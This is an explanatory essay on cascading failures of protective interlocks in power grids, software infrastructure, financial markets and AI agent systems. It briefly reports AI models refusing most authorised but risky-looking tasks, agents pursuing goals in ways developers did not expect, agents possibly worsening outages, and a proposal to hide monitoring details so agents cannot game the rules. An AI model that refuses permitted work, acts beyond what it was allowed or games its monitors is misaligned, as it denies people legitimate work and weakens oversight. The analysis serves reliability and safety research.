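A wave of outages in November 2026 affected air travel, banks and office software. In *Trust, but prepare*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) attributed them to updates of old systems, rushed fixes for flaws that AI had found, and cyberattacks, some carried out by AI. In the best-known case, which grounded flights across the United States, a network problem overwhelmed older equipment while engineers were replacing copper wires with optical fibre. VandeHei and Allen do not list automatic protective action as a cause, but their categories are broad, so interlocks could still have made some of the outages worse.

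### Agents as incident responders

AI agents may also become involved in cascades by repairing other systems. Boris Tane, who founded a company to develop the idea, argues that agents should respond first when software fails. They would investigate alerts, fix what they could, and call a person only when they could not solve the problem, passing on the evidence they had gathered. Tane expects that most teams will not adopt this arrangement.

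Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, predicts that agents will resolve many incidents but that some of their repairs will make a failure worse. To be useful, the agents need permission to change a running system without asking. In a complex enough incident, they might try a series of failed repairs before anyone intervened. Engineers would then have to understand both the original fault and everything the agents had done, possibly while the agents were still making changes.

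The disagreement is about whether an agent can recognise, before it does harm, that it can't solve a problem. Hochstein cites a security incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which agents pursued their goals in ways their developers had not expected. Hochstein infers that agents repairing software could be just as unpredictable, but doesn't give an example of one making an outage worse.

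The AWS outage partly supports both views. Monitoring detected the load balancer problem at 06:52, but engineers did not disable the failover until 09:36. A capable agent might have found this solution sooner, but a guardrail against turning off safeguards could have prevented it from disabling the failover. The EC2 failure is closer to Hochstein's scenario, because engineers had no established procedure to follow. An agent that responded to the "insufficient capacity" errors by requesting more machines would have added to the load engineers were trying to reduce.

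## Why many protective devices act at the same moment

Retries, failovers and fallback rules pass stress from one component to the next. Interlocks can also trip at almost the same time, because they have similar limits and respond to the same disturbance. On 28 April 2025, overvoltage relays across Spain disconnected power plants within seconds of one another. Mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power, and more than 50 million people went without electricity, some of them for 16 hours.

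In March 2026, ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, published the findings of a 49-member expert panel in *28 April 2025 Blackout*. The report describes the blackout as the first in continental Europe in which generators disconnected in a cascade as the voltage rose.

### How high voltage spread through the Spanish grid

Low voltage helped to trip the relays in Ohio in 2003, but in Spain the voltage was too high. Voltage depends largely on reactive power: equipment that produces it raises the voltage nearby, and equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage. Bialek (2026) explains in *Iberian blackout* that a transmission line produces a nearly constant amount of reactive power and consumes an amount that grows with the square of its current. A lightly loaded line therefore produces more than it consumes, which raises the voltage.

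Spain's wind and solar plants were holding the voltage down by absorbing reactive power. However, most of them absorbed it in a fixed proportion to the power they generated, whatever the voltage was. This created a loop:

1. The voltage at a plant rises past the limit on its overvoltage relay.
2. The relay disconnects the plant.
3. The grid loses the reactive power that the plant was absorbing, and nearby lines carry less current, so they consume less too.
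4. The voltage rises further and reaches the limits of other plants.

The fixed proportion depends on a plant's power factor, the ratio of its real power to its total power in MVA:

reactive power = real power × tan(arccos(power factor))

A plant operating at a power factor of 0.98 absorbs about 0.2 MVAr of reactive power for each megawatt it generates. When the plant reduces its output, it absorbs less reactive power, which raises the voltage. Albustami and Taha calculate in the 2026 version of *The Iberian Blackout* that a cut of 500 megawatts shortly before the first large trip removed about 100 MVAr of absorption.

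The voltage was already under pressure by then. Power had swung back and forth across the grid twice in the previous half hour, and operators damped the swings by reconnecting ten 400-kilovolt lines and reducing exports to France. Both measures worked, but they left less current on each line and so raised the voltage. The final minute went as follows:

| Time | Event | Generation lost |
|---|---|---|
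| 12:32:00–12:32:48 | Large renewable plants reduce their output | about 500 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips and cuts off several plants | 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz trip | 727 MW |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces trip | 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and load shedding begins | |
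| 12:33:21 | The last alternating-current lines to France open | |

The blackout was complete at 12:33:29, according to Digital Substation, a trade publication. In its summary of the final report, the lost load was 25,638 megawatts in Spain and 5,900 megawatts in Portugal, which was all the demand in both countries.

Press accounts give different figures partly because they start counting at different points. The collapse took about 90 seconds from the start of the final voltage rise, or 32 seconds from the Granada trip. The three large groups of trips in ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a set of slides on the findings, total 2,010 megawatts. Some accounts give a figure of more than 2,500 megawatts, which appears to include the earlier reductions in output.

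Spain had equipment that could have lowered the voltage, but too little of it responded in time. Only ten conventional power plants, mostly in the centre and north, were providing continuous voltage control, while the trips began in the south. Several conventional generators had also missed their reactive power targets that morning. Operators had to manually switch on shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power. About 58% of the reactor capacity was connected at 12:32, and operators had no time to connect the rest.

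Portugal requires wind and solar plants to help control the voltage automatically, and no generator there disconnected before 12:33:18. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) notes that Spain's renewable plants could have provided the same service, but Spanish rules did not require it.

### Why so many relays were close to tripping

Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt grid to operate at up to 435 kilovolts, whereas the usual European limit is 420. Generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on when they entered service, according to POWER Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. At the top of the permitted range, the voltage was therefore at most 5 kilovolts below the level at which plants were allowed to disconnect.

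Some plants disconnected earlier than the rules allowed. Digital Substation reports at least ten trips that did not comply with the requirements. Some relays had limits below the required level, and others tripped without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass. These relays still worked as engineers had set them, so they meet the definition of interlocks in a trip cascade. The expert panel did not assign legal responsibility, but Spain's regulator began investigating the grid operator and several power companies in April 2026.

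Other relays measured voltage at a different point from the one the grid operator was watching. The Granada trip happened when the 400-kilovolt grid was at 417.9 kilovolts, well within its limit. The relay was across a transformer, on a 220-kilovolt network, and its limit was 242 kilovolts, 10% above the nominal voltage. A fixed setting on the transformer made the voltage on that side higher than the roughly 230 kilovolts its nominal ratio would have given, so the relay tripped.

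Small solar installations added to the problem, and neither the national operator nor the local network companies could monitor or control most units below one megawatt. Data from two manufacturers of inverters, which connect solar panels to the grid, showed that rooftop systems tripped as the transmission voltage rose. Homes that had been using their own solar power then drew from the grid instead. Demand on local networks rose by about 317 megawatts before the Granada trip, partly because these homes drew more power and partly because some equipment uses more power at a higher voltage.

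Poor records also limited what the investigation could establish. Bialek reports that the causes of many trips among small generators remain unknown. The panel's static models reproduced only 3 to 4 kilovolts of the final 16 to 17 kilovolt rise measured at Granada. Trips so close together can also make it hard to separate cause from effect. In its first report, the panel gave a voltage of 435.4 kilovolts at one of the Badajoz trips but, according to Modern Power Systems, warned that the loss of generation might already have affected that reading.

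### Why load shedding made the voltage worse

Load shedding means deliberately dropping some demand to save the rest of the system. Relays in Spain and Portugal did this automatically, as designed, when the frequency fell. But customers' equipment usually absorbs reactive power, and supplying customers keeps current flowing through the lines, both of which hold the voltage down. Disconnecting customers removed these restraints, and more generators tripped. Cutting off a neighbourhood can also disconnect its solar panels, which reduces the generation that load shedding is meant to support.

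The relays that shed load measured frequency, while the generators were tripping on voltage. Shedding load was the correct response to the falling frequency, but it made the voltage problem worse. Heavier spinning machines would have slowed the fall in frequency, but the panel found that Spain and Portugal would still have lost synchronism with the rest of Europe.

### Predicting which relay will trip next

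Albustami and Taha developed a method that could warn operators before such a cascade begins. For each possible event, such as the loss of a plant, it calculates how far the voltage would rise at every overvoltage relay, and compares the rise with the relay's remaining margin:

K = voltage rise at the relay / (trip limit − present voltage)

A K of 1 or more means the voltage would reach the relay's limit. For example, if the voltage at a relay is 1.0% of nominal below the limit and a neighbouring plant's trip would raise it by 1.1%, K is 1.1. The method then adds the effects of all the plants it expects to trip, checks the remaining relays again, and repeats until no more relays reach their limits. The method resembles the CASCADE model, but gives each relay its own margin and each pair of plants its own transfer of stress.

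Albustami and Taha tested the method on 185 events in four simulated grids. In detailed simulations, 55 of the events caused further plants to trip within a second. The method flagged all 55 and five that caused no further trips. No plant tripped after any of the 122 events it had certified as safe. The method was less accurate about how far a cascade would spread, correctly predicting 372 individual trips but also predicting 264 that did not happen.

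They also simulated a collapse like Spain's on a larger network. Renewable plants reduced their output by 708 megawatts over 48 seconds, and the researchers changed one condition at a time:

| Condition | Plants tripped before the area separated | Time from first trip to separation |
|---|---|---|
| Relays wait 1 second | 16 (3,209 MW) | 4.1 seconds |
| Relays wait 0.05 seconds | 26 (5,253 MW) | 2.3 seconds |
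| Tripped plants' absorption stays on the grid | 6 (1,782 MW) | 40 seconds |
| Plants adjust reactive power to the voltage | none | no separation |

In the third condition, which isolates the effect of the loop, a tripped plant's absorption stayed in place, and far fewer plants tripped after it. In another run, the researchers removed the plants' overvoltage relays. No large plant tripped, and the area still separated after 84 seconds but kept running on its own. The simulation did not include the damage that the missing relays would have prevented.

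These results support the panel's explanation but don't independently prove it. In 57 simulations of the network's original state and close variants, the area never separated. To make it separate, Albustami and Taha had to make the area more like Spain, for instance by weakening its connections to its neighbours and adding a surplus of reactive power. Even then, the voltage rose more slowly than at Granada.

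The method also needs accurate information about each relay. It could certify 110 of the 185 events as safe with direct measurements of the voltage at the relays, but none with measurements from the main transmission grid only. An uncertainty of about 1% in the trip limits removed nearly every certificate in three of the four grids. Undisclosed limits on suppliers' agents would make similar predictions difficult.

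### How data centres in Virginia left the grid together

Data centres have their own protective devices, which disconnect them from the grid when its voltage becomes abnormal. NERC's *Incident Review* describes how data centres in Virginia disconnected about 1,500 megawatts of demand in this way on 10 July 2024. A lightning-protection device had failed on a 230-kilovolt line and caused a permanent fault. The line's relays cleared the fault correctly, then automatically reconnected the line in case the fault had gone. They tried three times from each end, which produced six faults in 82 seconds. Each fault lasted less than a tenth of a second, but the voltage nearby fell to between 25% and 40% of normal.

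A data centre has batteries that take over when the grid voltage drops. In many designs, the computers return to grid power once the voltage recovers. But some data centres also count the dips, and if they detect a set number within a set time, typically three in a minute, they move to backup power and stay there until someone reconnects them by hand. The third dip in Virginia came 16 seconds after the first. About 1,260 megawatts of demand left the grid at that moment and did not return for hours.

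Each setting was reasonable on its own. Faults on power lines often clear by themselves, so it makes sense for relays to try reconnecting a line, and it makes sense for a data centre to stop relying on the grid after repeated dips. If the relays had tried to reconnect only once, there would have been two dips, too few to trip a counter set at three. This was mainly a common-mode failure rather than a cascade, because the data centres were responding to the same dips and not to one another's departure.

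A larger event on 22 July 2026 combined the two. After a fault on a line in northern Virginia, data centres disconnected 2,970 megawatts of demand, according to PJM. The loss of load raised the voltage, and a second group then disconnected another 1,099 megawatts. The second wave was 37% of the first in megawatts, which corresponds to a λ of 0.37 for that stage. The cascade went no further, and the grid stayed stable. The net loss was about 3,800 megawatts, somewhat less than the sum of the two waves.

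Shalin Savalia, an engineer who designs power systems for data centres, argues in POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that companies reused the same designs from site to site until "correlated design produced correlated tripping", even though no individual setting was wrong. The counting rule had been harmless to the grid when data centres were small. The events of 2024 and 2026 still looked like successes from inside each building, because the computers kept running.

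NERC's *Essential Action to Industry* (2026), an alert issued in May, set out seven actions for grid companies, including collecting data centres' protection settings and installing devices to record how data centres respond to faults. Companies had to report their progress but did not have to take the actions. In July, FERC ordered NERC to produce enforceable standards. A first set passed NERC's final ballot in October and would cover computing loads of at least 50 megawatts that connect at 100 kilovolts or more (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC and PJM each submitted proposals to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). PJM (2026) wants its rules to keep data centres connected during routine disturbances. NERC's requirements for this are not due until 2027.

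### What AI agents have in common

AI agents may share a base model, a guardrail service, default settings, a provider or an update. Any of these could make their interlocks trip at the same time.

Agents that run on the same base model are likely to refuse some of the same requests. Suppose the insurance company uses one model for its document, triage and assessment agents, and a claim contains a detailed medical report on a stabbing. If the model misclassifies the report as a request about violence, all three agents may refuse to process it, and rerouting the claim among them would not help.

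A shared guardrail service can affect agents from many companies at once. The classifier that reacted to "What is protein?" was part of a public model, so the same harmless question could have sent many users to a weaker model. A service that blocked the question could have stopped work in every system that used the service.

Default settings are the closest parallel to the data centres' counting rule. Developers often keep a software package's default values, such as Claude Code's limit of three denials in a row or the two automatic retries in OpenAI's Python toolkit. Each default may be sensible for one agent, but nobody chose it with thousands of agents in mind.

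An outage at a provider can stop all its customers' agents, and if the provider suspends one company's account, many of that company's agents can stop. An update can change every agent's behaviour on the same day. Such a change is hard to catch by testing beforehand, because the tests were run on the earlier version.

Reliability engineers often describe shared causes with the beta-factor model. If p is the chance that a component trips in a given hour, and β is the share of its trips that come from a cause common to all n components, then approximately:

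chance that all n trip = βp + [(1 − β)p]ⁿ

Suppose each of the insurer's five agents has a 1% chance of a false trip in any hour. If the trips are independent, all five will trip in the same hour about once in a million years. If a tenth of the trips have a shared cause (β = 0.1), all five will trip together about once every six weeks. Each agent trips just as often in both cases, so tests of individual agents would not reveal the difference. Nobody has published a value of β for interlocks on AI agents, so this calculation only illustrates how much a small fraction of shared causes can matter.

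### Whether different models make the same mistakes

Using models from different companies would make protective devices less likely to act at the same moment only if the models behaved differently. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. In one set of multiple-choice results, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Picking at random from three wrong options would have produced a match a third of the time.

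Models with the same developer or architecture made more similar errors. Larger and more accurate models also tended to make the same errors, even when they came from different companies. This makes variety harder for a developer to get, because the models most worth using are also the most alike in their errors.

Some of the agreement may have come from the questions. A multiple-choice question can have one wrong answer that is much more tempting than the others, and many people would probably choose it too. If the official answer is wrong, accurate models could also appear to share an error. But a developer who relies on one model to catch another's mistakes has the same problem whatever the reason for the agreement.

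The 60% figure does not apply directly to refusals, because two models that both refuse always agree, while two that both answer wrongly can choose different answers. The useful measure for refusals is how often one model refuses a harmless request that another has already refused. Kim and colleagues did not measure this.

In AgentBoundary, GPT-5.5 failed to complete 71.3% of authorised tasks that looked risky, and Claude Opus 4.8 failed to complete 59.6%. If both models attempted the same tasks, they must have both failed on at least 30.9% of them, because the two rates add up to 130.9%. Opus 4.8 would therefore have failed on between 43% and 84% of GPT-5.5's unfinished tasks if someone had passed them on, compared with about 60% if the failures were independent. The overall rates are not enough to determine whether the models' failures were correlated, and some of the failures reflected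 a lack of skill.

Refusals also depend heavily on the training a model receives after its initial training on text. In the same tests, the "uncensored" version of Qwen3.8-27B completed far more of the authorised tasks than the ordinary version. Agents with the same base model could therefore refuse different requests, and companies with similar safety rules could train different models to refuse the same ones. Correlated refusals are plausible, but the evidence on wrong answers does not show how common such refusals are.

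### When one protective component stops many systems

The clearest cases of shared safeguards causing widespread failures come from conventional software. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its Falcon software, which monitors computers for attacks. Microsoft estimated that the update crashed 8.5 million Windows machines. These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but they included computers at airlines, hospitals and banks.

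CrowdStrike traced the crash to a mismatch between two parts of its Falcon software. A new detection rule used 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20. When Falcon tried to read the missing input, it read memory it should not have used. Because Falcon runs in the most privileged part of Windows, the operating system halted the whole machine, a safeguard against corrupted data. An earlier test had not exposed the fault because it accepted any value for the 21st input.

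CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many affected machines crashed again each time they restarted, so technicians had to repair them by hand. The machines failed together because they had received the same file, not because they had overloaded one another. A backup computer did not help a company if it also ran Falcon.

Cloudflare, a company that carries and filters traffic for a large share of the world's websites, had a similar failure on 18 November 2025. One of its services estimates whether each visitor is a person or a bot, using a file of characteristics that it refreshes every few minutes. After a change to database permissions, a query began returning duplicate entries, and the file doubled in size. The service normally needed about 60 characteristics, but the file now exceeded the limit of 200 that Cloudflare had set to control memory use. When the software read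 the oversized file, it crashed instead of continuing with the previous one. Visitors to many websites got error messages, and ChatGPT and Claude were affected.

Some customers were still using an older version of Cloudflare's software, which did not crash but gave every visitor a bot score of zero. Websites set to block likely bots therefore blocked real people too. Their rules worked as configured, but they all relied on the same wrong score from Cloudflare.

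The failure was also hard to diagnose. At first only part of the database produced the bad file, so good and bad versions alternated, and the system kept recovering and failing again. Engineers initially suspected an attack. They restored most traffic after about three hours by stopping the release of new files and sending out an earlier one.

Both cases concern the kind of infrastructure that AI agents depend on, though neither involved a failure among interacting agents. A company could build its agents on three different models and still lose all of them if their traffic passed through the same filter.

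### How much mixing models would help

Reid and colleagues describe the benefit of using different models as real but limited. The benefit is clearest where one model can take over from another. Suppose two models each wrongly refuse 2% of requests, and the second receives whatever the first refuses:

| Chance that the second model also refuses | Requests that both refuse |
|---|---|
| 2% (independent refusals) | 0.04% |
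| 50% | 1% |
| 90% | 1.8% |

Sending refused requests to a second model removes nearly all the false trips if the two models' refusals are independent, but only half of them if the second model refuses half of what the first refuses. It also gives an attacker a second chance, since the second model may accept a harmful request that the first rightly refused.

Using different providers can cause more delays when agents work in a chain. Suppose each provider is unavailable 0.5% of the time. If all five of the insurer's agents use one provider, the insurer cannot process claims 0.5% of the time. If each agent uses a different provider, and the outages are independent, at least one agent is unavailable about 2.5% of the time. All five agents are much less likely to fail at once, but a claim that needs all five is held up about five times as often. The insurer would benefit only if each agent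 had an alternative provider.

Those alternatives also need spare capacity. If two providers are each running at 60% of capacity and one fails, sending all its work to the other would raise the load there to 120% and trip that provider's rate limits. An arrangement meant to prevent a common-mode failure would then have caused a trip cascade, and the second provider's customers might have been better off without it.

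Updating systems at different times can help even when they all run the same software. After its failure, CrowdStrike began releasing this kind of update in stages, so that a fault could appear on a small group of machines before it reached the rest. Staged releases would also suit updates to guardrails and models, but some agents would wait longer for a new protection, which matters when attackers are already using the weakness it closes.

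Giving similar interlocks slightly different limits or delays would also keep them from acting at the same moment. Whether this prevents a collapse depends on how each trip affects the devices that haven't tripped. If a hundred agents are overloading one database and ten of them pause, the load falls and the other ninety may be able to continue. In Spain, however, every generator that tripped raised the voltage for those still connected. Different limits there would have spread the trips out and perhaps given automatic controls more time, but each trip would still have pushed the remaining generators closer to their limits.

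## How trading programs that paused themselves deepened a market crash

Trading programs owned by rival firms have reacted to one another for many years, and many have their own interlocks. The first programs described here follow fixed rules and are not language models, but they are the closest observed case of interacting automated agents with separate safeguards. Each firm sets its own limits, its program acts faster than a person could, and every trade or withdrawal changes conditions for the other firms. On 6 May 2010 these safeguards deepened the "flash crash", in which US share prices fell by about 9% and largely recovered within the hour.

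### How the buyers disappeared

A market needs somebody willing to buy whenever an owner wants to sell. Often that buyer is a market maker, a firm that continuously offers to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one. The offers waiting in a market make up its depth, which determines how much people can trade before the price moves. By 2010, programs were making many of these offers, and firms had set the programs to pause after unusually sharp price moves.

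The staffs of the SEC and the CFTC, which regulate US securities and futures markets, reconstructed the crash in a joint report that September. In New York time, the main steps were:

1. At 14:32, a large investor's program began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures that track the S&P 500 share index. It sold in proportion to recent trading volume, whatever the price.
2. Other traders bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. By 14:45 it had sold about 35,000 contracts, worth $1.9 billion.
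3. Offers to buy ran out. At 14:45:28 they covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of the depth at the start of the day.
4. Traders who had bought E-Minis sold shares and index funds to offset the risk, so the fall spread to the stock market. Market makers' programs there detected the sharp moves and paused.
5. Staff at each firm decided whether to restart. Some firms offered lower prices or bought less, and a significant number withdrew completely.
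6. Orders to sell at any price then met placeholder offers, some as low as a penny. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those of moments earlier.

The pauses made sense for each firm. A program that trades on a false price can lose a lot of money in seconds, and firms told the regulators that their main concern was the accuracy of their data. According to testimony to the Senate Homeland Security Committee, heavy trading had also delayed market data, so some of the firms' suspicion was justified. But a real collapse in prices can look much like a faulty data feed, just as the relays in Ohio registered a heavy load as a short circuit.

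Firms also worried about what would happen if they kept trading. Passages from the regulators' report in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* list their risk limits, their losses that day and the possibility that exchanges would cancel trades. If an exchange cancelled a firm's purchase of a share but not its resale, the firm would owe a share it didn't have. Some firms feared that there had been a catastrophe they had not yet heard about.

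These pauses could make each sale lower the price further. Suppose, for simplicity, that 20 market makers each offer to buy 100 shares at every cent below the current price. A sale of 40,000 shares lowers the price by 20 cents. If ten of the firms then pause, the next sale of the same size lowers it by 40 cents. If five more pause, a third sale lowers it by 80 cents. Together, the three sales lower the price by $1.40, compared with 60 cents if every firm had kept trading.

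### Whether the pauses formed a trip cascade

The crash clearly meets three of the four conditions for a trip cascade. Interlocks paused trading programs, they did so as their owners had set them to, and the pauses added stress elsewhere by leaving fewer buyers to absorb the same sales. The fourth condition, that this stress made other interlocks act, is harder to show. Many firms' programs may have paused in response to the same initial fall, which would be a common-mode failure. The regulators' report does not give the order of the firms' pauses or trace one pause to another.

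The New York Stock Exchange's own interlock provides better evidence. It slowed trading in any share whose price moved too far too quickly, but other exchanges could keep trading that share as before. According to CME Group, which owns the exchange where E-Minis trade, the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in Procter & Gamble at 14:45:52. Orders went to other exchanges, where the share reached its low of $39.37 after 83 seconds, more than a third below the previous day's close.

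The likely sequence is therefore that market makers' pauses thinned the market for individual shares, which let prices fall far enough to trip the New York exchange's interlock, and the interlock then sent orders to exchanges with even fewer buyers. This would meet the fourth condition. The last step is the least certain, since CME Group described the other exchanges only as "possibly less liquid". CME Group also owned a futures exchange, so it had an interest in drawing attention to problems in the stock market.

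### The five-second pause in the futures market

The E-Mini market had an interlock that paused trading in the contract for all traders at once. It guarded against a chain reaction among stop orders, which are instructions to sell if the price falls to a chosen level. Each sale can push the price down to the level that activates the next order. The interlock triggered if the exchange's software calculated that activated stop orders would move the price too far.

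Duffy (2010), testifying to the Senate for CME Group, said the price fell 12.75 points, a little over 1%, in about half a second before the pause began at 14:45:28. Trading resumed five seconds later at 1,056.75. Over the next three minutes the price rose to 1,097, a gain of almost 4%.

When one firm pauses, its offers to buy disappear but the sellers remain, so the other buyers have more to absorb. A market-wide pause stops the selling too, and gives buyers time to check their data and place new offers before trading resumes. It also prevents traders from sending orders elsewhere in that market, whereas a software circuit breaker leaves callers free to send their work to another service.

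The timing fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because prices might have been low enough to attract buyers even without the pause. However, the recovery did not depend on the large seller stopping, because its program kept selling until about 14:51, as the price rose. The pause also covered only the futures market, and Procter & Gamble's shares reached their low well after the E-Mini had begun to recover.

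Regulators responded by making the stock exchanges act together. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) describes the first version of the new rules, under which a 10% move in a share within five minutes stopped trading in that share on every US exchange for five minutes. Orders could no longer go to another exchange during a pause, but each share still had a separate interlock.

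### More than a thousand halts in one morning

On 24 August 2015, US markets opened sharply lower after markets fell around the world. The exchanges were using a system called limit up-limit down, which keeps a security's price within a band around its recent average and pauses trading if the price stays at the edge. WisdomTree's *ETFs* (2016) counts more than 1,200 halts that morning. The system paused trading when prices fell and again when they recovered, so it sometimes delayed the correction of a price that was already too low.

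Many of the halted securities were exchange-traded funds, which hold a collection of other investments and trade like a single share. A fund's price normally stays near the value of its holdings because traders profit from any gap. If a fund holding $100 of shares sells for $95, a trader can buy the fund, sell the shares and earn close to $5. But the trader needs current share prices to know the gap exists, and must be able to sell the shares to lock in the profit. If enough of the shares are halted, a trader who buys the fund risks losing money.

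A halt in one security can remove information and trading opportunities that keep the price of another, such as a fund, stable. If traders withdraw, the fund may fall far enough to be halted too, a trip cascade caused by missing information. Futures prices could not supply that information before the market opened because they had already fallen to their own limit.

It is uncertain how much of the day's trouble arose this way. The SEC's chair, quoted in Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs*, confirmed that many of the paused securities were exchange-traded products and that some traded far below the value of their holdings, but did not say that the pauses had caused the discounts. Heavy selling could have caused both the pauses and the discounts. More than two years later, the SEC (2017) published a study it had commissioned on the effects in linked options and futures,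 but still called the analysis exploratory.

### China's four-day circuit breaker

Pausing the whole market avoids these gaps between securities, but it can cause other problems. At the start of 2016, China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker tied to the CSI 300 share index. A 5% move in the index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move stopped it for the rest of the day.

The market hit both limits on 4 January, the first day of the new rule. Prices began falling when the market opened at 09:30, and the 5% pause came at about 13:13, according to CFA Institute's *China's Circuit Breaker* (2016). The first 5% fall took more than two hours of trading, excluding the lunch break. After the pause, the market fell to the second limit within minutes.

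On 7 January both limits tripped again, and the market closed for the day within half an hour of opening. Trading was paused for 15 of those minutes, so the whole fall took less than 15 minutes of trading. The regulator suspended the mechanism that evening. By then, share prices had fallen 12% in Shanghai and 15% in Shenzhen since the end of December, according to BOFIT (2016), a research institute at Finland's central bank.

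Critics blamed the magnet effect, in which traders rush to sell before a halt and so make the halt more likely. Suppose a fund must raise cash by the end of the day, the market is down 5%, and trading will close if the fall reaches 7%. If the fund waits for a better price, it might not be able to sell at all, so it sells immediately. Other investors who expect such sales have a reason to sell first. This selling pushes prices towards the limit, even if no new information about the companies has arrived.

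China's limits were only two percentage points apart, and the 15-minute pause at the first gave traders time to anticipate the second. Analysts quoted in Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016) said the limits were too low and too close together. Prices fell quickly after each pause, which supports their view. The regulator's admission that the mechanism had done more harm than good is further support, because the regulator had little to gain by criticising a rule it had just introduced.

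Investors had another reason to sell that week, however, because a six-month ban on sales by shareholders owning more than 5% of a company was due to end on 8 January. According to Monash Lens' *Just another bad day in the office for China's lonely stock traders* (2017), some predicted that more than 1 trillion yuan of shares could reach the market. The regulator also denied that the circuit breaker was the main cause of the slump, and at least one analysis of trading within each day found no magnet effect.

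The two days on which the limits tripped cannot settle the dispute, because nobody knows how prices would have moved on those days without a circuit breaker. Prices falling fast enough to reach a limit will often keep falling whether or not the limit exists, so a rapid approach is weak evidence that the limit attracted them.

China's experience shows that making a pause common to all traders isn't enough. The E-Mini pause ended before anyone could plan around it, and traders could not see the waiting stop orders that it depended on. China's limits were public, so traders could watch the index approach them. The selling in the E-Mini also came partly from programs reacting to one another, whereas Chinese investors sold because they expected a large new supply of shares later in the week. A few minutes without trading could interrupt the programs' reactions but did not change what Chinese investors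 expected.

### Proposals for markets of AI agents

If AI agents begin to buy services from one another, their markets may need circuit breakers too. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) calls such a market a sandbox economy, which can be sealed off from the human economy or connected to it. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes safeguards for these markets, including circuit breakers that act in stages. Monitoring software would look for warning signs such as a sudden rise in transactions between agents, or one group of agents taking an unusual share of the computing resources. The mildest responses would raise the cost of transactions or limit how often particular agents can make requests, and the strongest would pause all non-essential activity.

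Tomašev and colleagues don't test the design, but the market cases suggest how it could fail. A limit on one fast agent resembles the New York exchange's slowdown of a single share. If the limited agent's customers can switch to another agent, their requests may push that agent to its own limit. A pause across the whole market would prevent this, but its designers would have to decide in advance which activity is essential.

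Ending a pause could also cause a new overload, because work would accumulate in the meantime. In the proposal, full operation resumes after somebody has classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it, which could take hours. Tomašev and colleagues recommend procedures for resuming safely and a way to track tasks that a stopped agent has delegated to others, but they don't specify how to prevent an overload when the backlog is released.

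They also recommend withholding details of the monitoring system from the agents, to prevent them from gaming the rules. This might reduce the magnet effect too, because an agent that doesn't know the limit has less reason to rush to trade before the market reaches it. But an agent could still learn about the limit from earlier pauses, and secret limits would make it harder for companies to plan for a halt.

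### Simulated crashes with language-model traders

Individual investors already use AI agents to trade. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) cites a figure from Robinhood, a retail broker, of more than 150,000 agentic trading accounts by September 2026. To find out what such agents might do together, Wang and Saxena first asked three language models how they would trade a holding of 300 shares in one company. After a fake headline about an investigation into the company, the DeepSeek and Gemini models sold every time, and OpenAI's Luna model sold in 77% of cases. When the models sold, they nearly always sold all 300 shares.

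Wang and Saxena then put hundreds of agents into a simulated market for one share worth $100. Each agent made a decision every four minutes, buying or selling with the probabilities measured in the first step. Other simulated traders bought whenever the price fell below $100. The fake headline alone lowered the price by 0.1%. With 100 agents following DeepSeek's pattern, it caused a fall of at least 5% in 2% of runs. That rose to 92% of runs with 200 agents and 100% with 300. In a smaller check, Luna made each decision live, and the market crashed as often as expected from the measured probabilities.

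The researchers also tested several interlocks, including a version of limit up-limit down. The table gives the average deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents, after the headline and in a separate crash that began with another trader's sales:

| Interlock | After fake headline | In a crash that began elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 17.3% |
| Limit up-limit down | 8.2% | 12.9% |
| Agent stops trading after a 3% loss | 3.6% | 9.2% |
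| Agents' new orders freeze for 10 minutes after a sharp fall | 1.1% | 9.2% |

Without any agents, the second crash reached 9.2%, so the last two interlocks both removed the agents' contribution. Limit up-limit down never paused trading after the headline because the agents' orders arrived over four minutes, and the five-minute average at the centre of its price band fell along with the price.

When one interlock was changed so that an agent that had lost 3% sold its shares instead of stopping, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 simulated shocks. Each sale lowered the price and pushed other agents past their own limits, so they sold too. This meets all four conditions for a trip cascade, if a rule that automatically closes an investor's position counts as an interlock. It is the closest experimental result to a trip cascade among AI agents, but it comes from a simulation in which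 fixed rules triggered these sales without input from a language model.

Using several models did little to prevent the main crash. When Wang and Saxena mixed the three models equally, 200 agents still crashed the market in 92% of runs. Varying the timing helped more, because spreading out the sales gave buyers time to absorb them. When each agent had its own decision cycle of between one and ten minutes, 400 agents caused a crash in only 13% of runs, though 600 did so in 97%.

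Separate pauses helped in the simulation but hurt in the 2010 crash because different kinds of agents paused. Most of the simulated agents that stopped would otherwise have sold, so stopping them reduced the downward pressure on the price. In 2010, the programs that paused had been buying. The simulation had no market makers with interlocks of their own, and its buyers never withdrew. It therefore supports halting agents that add to the load, but doesn't test what happens when a shock also halts the agents that absorb that load.

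### Where agents doing other work differ from traders

Every trader in a market follows the same price, and any trade can move it for everyone within a fraction of a second. Agents that process insurance claims or write software have no such shared signal. When an interlock stops one of these agents, the stoppage may affect only the few agents that exchange work with it, and they may not notice for hours.

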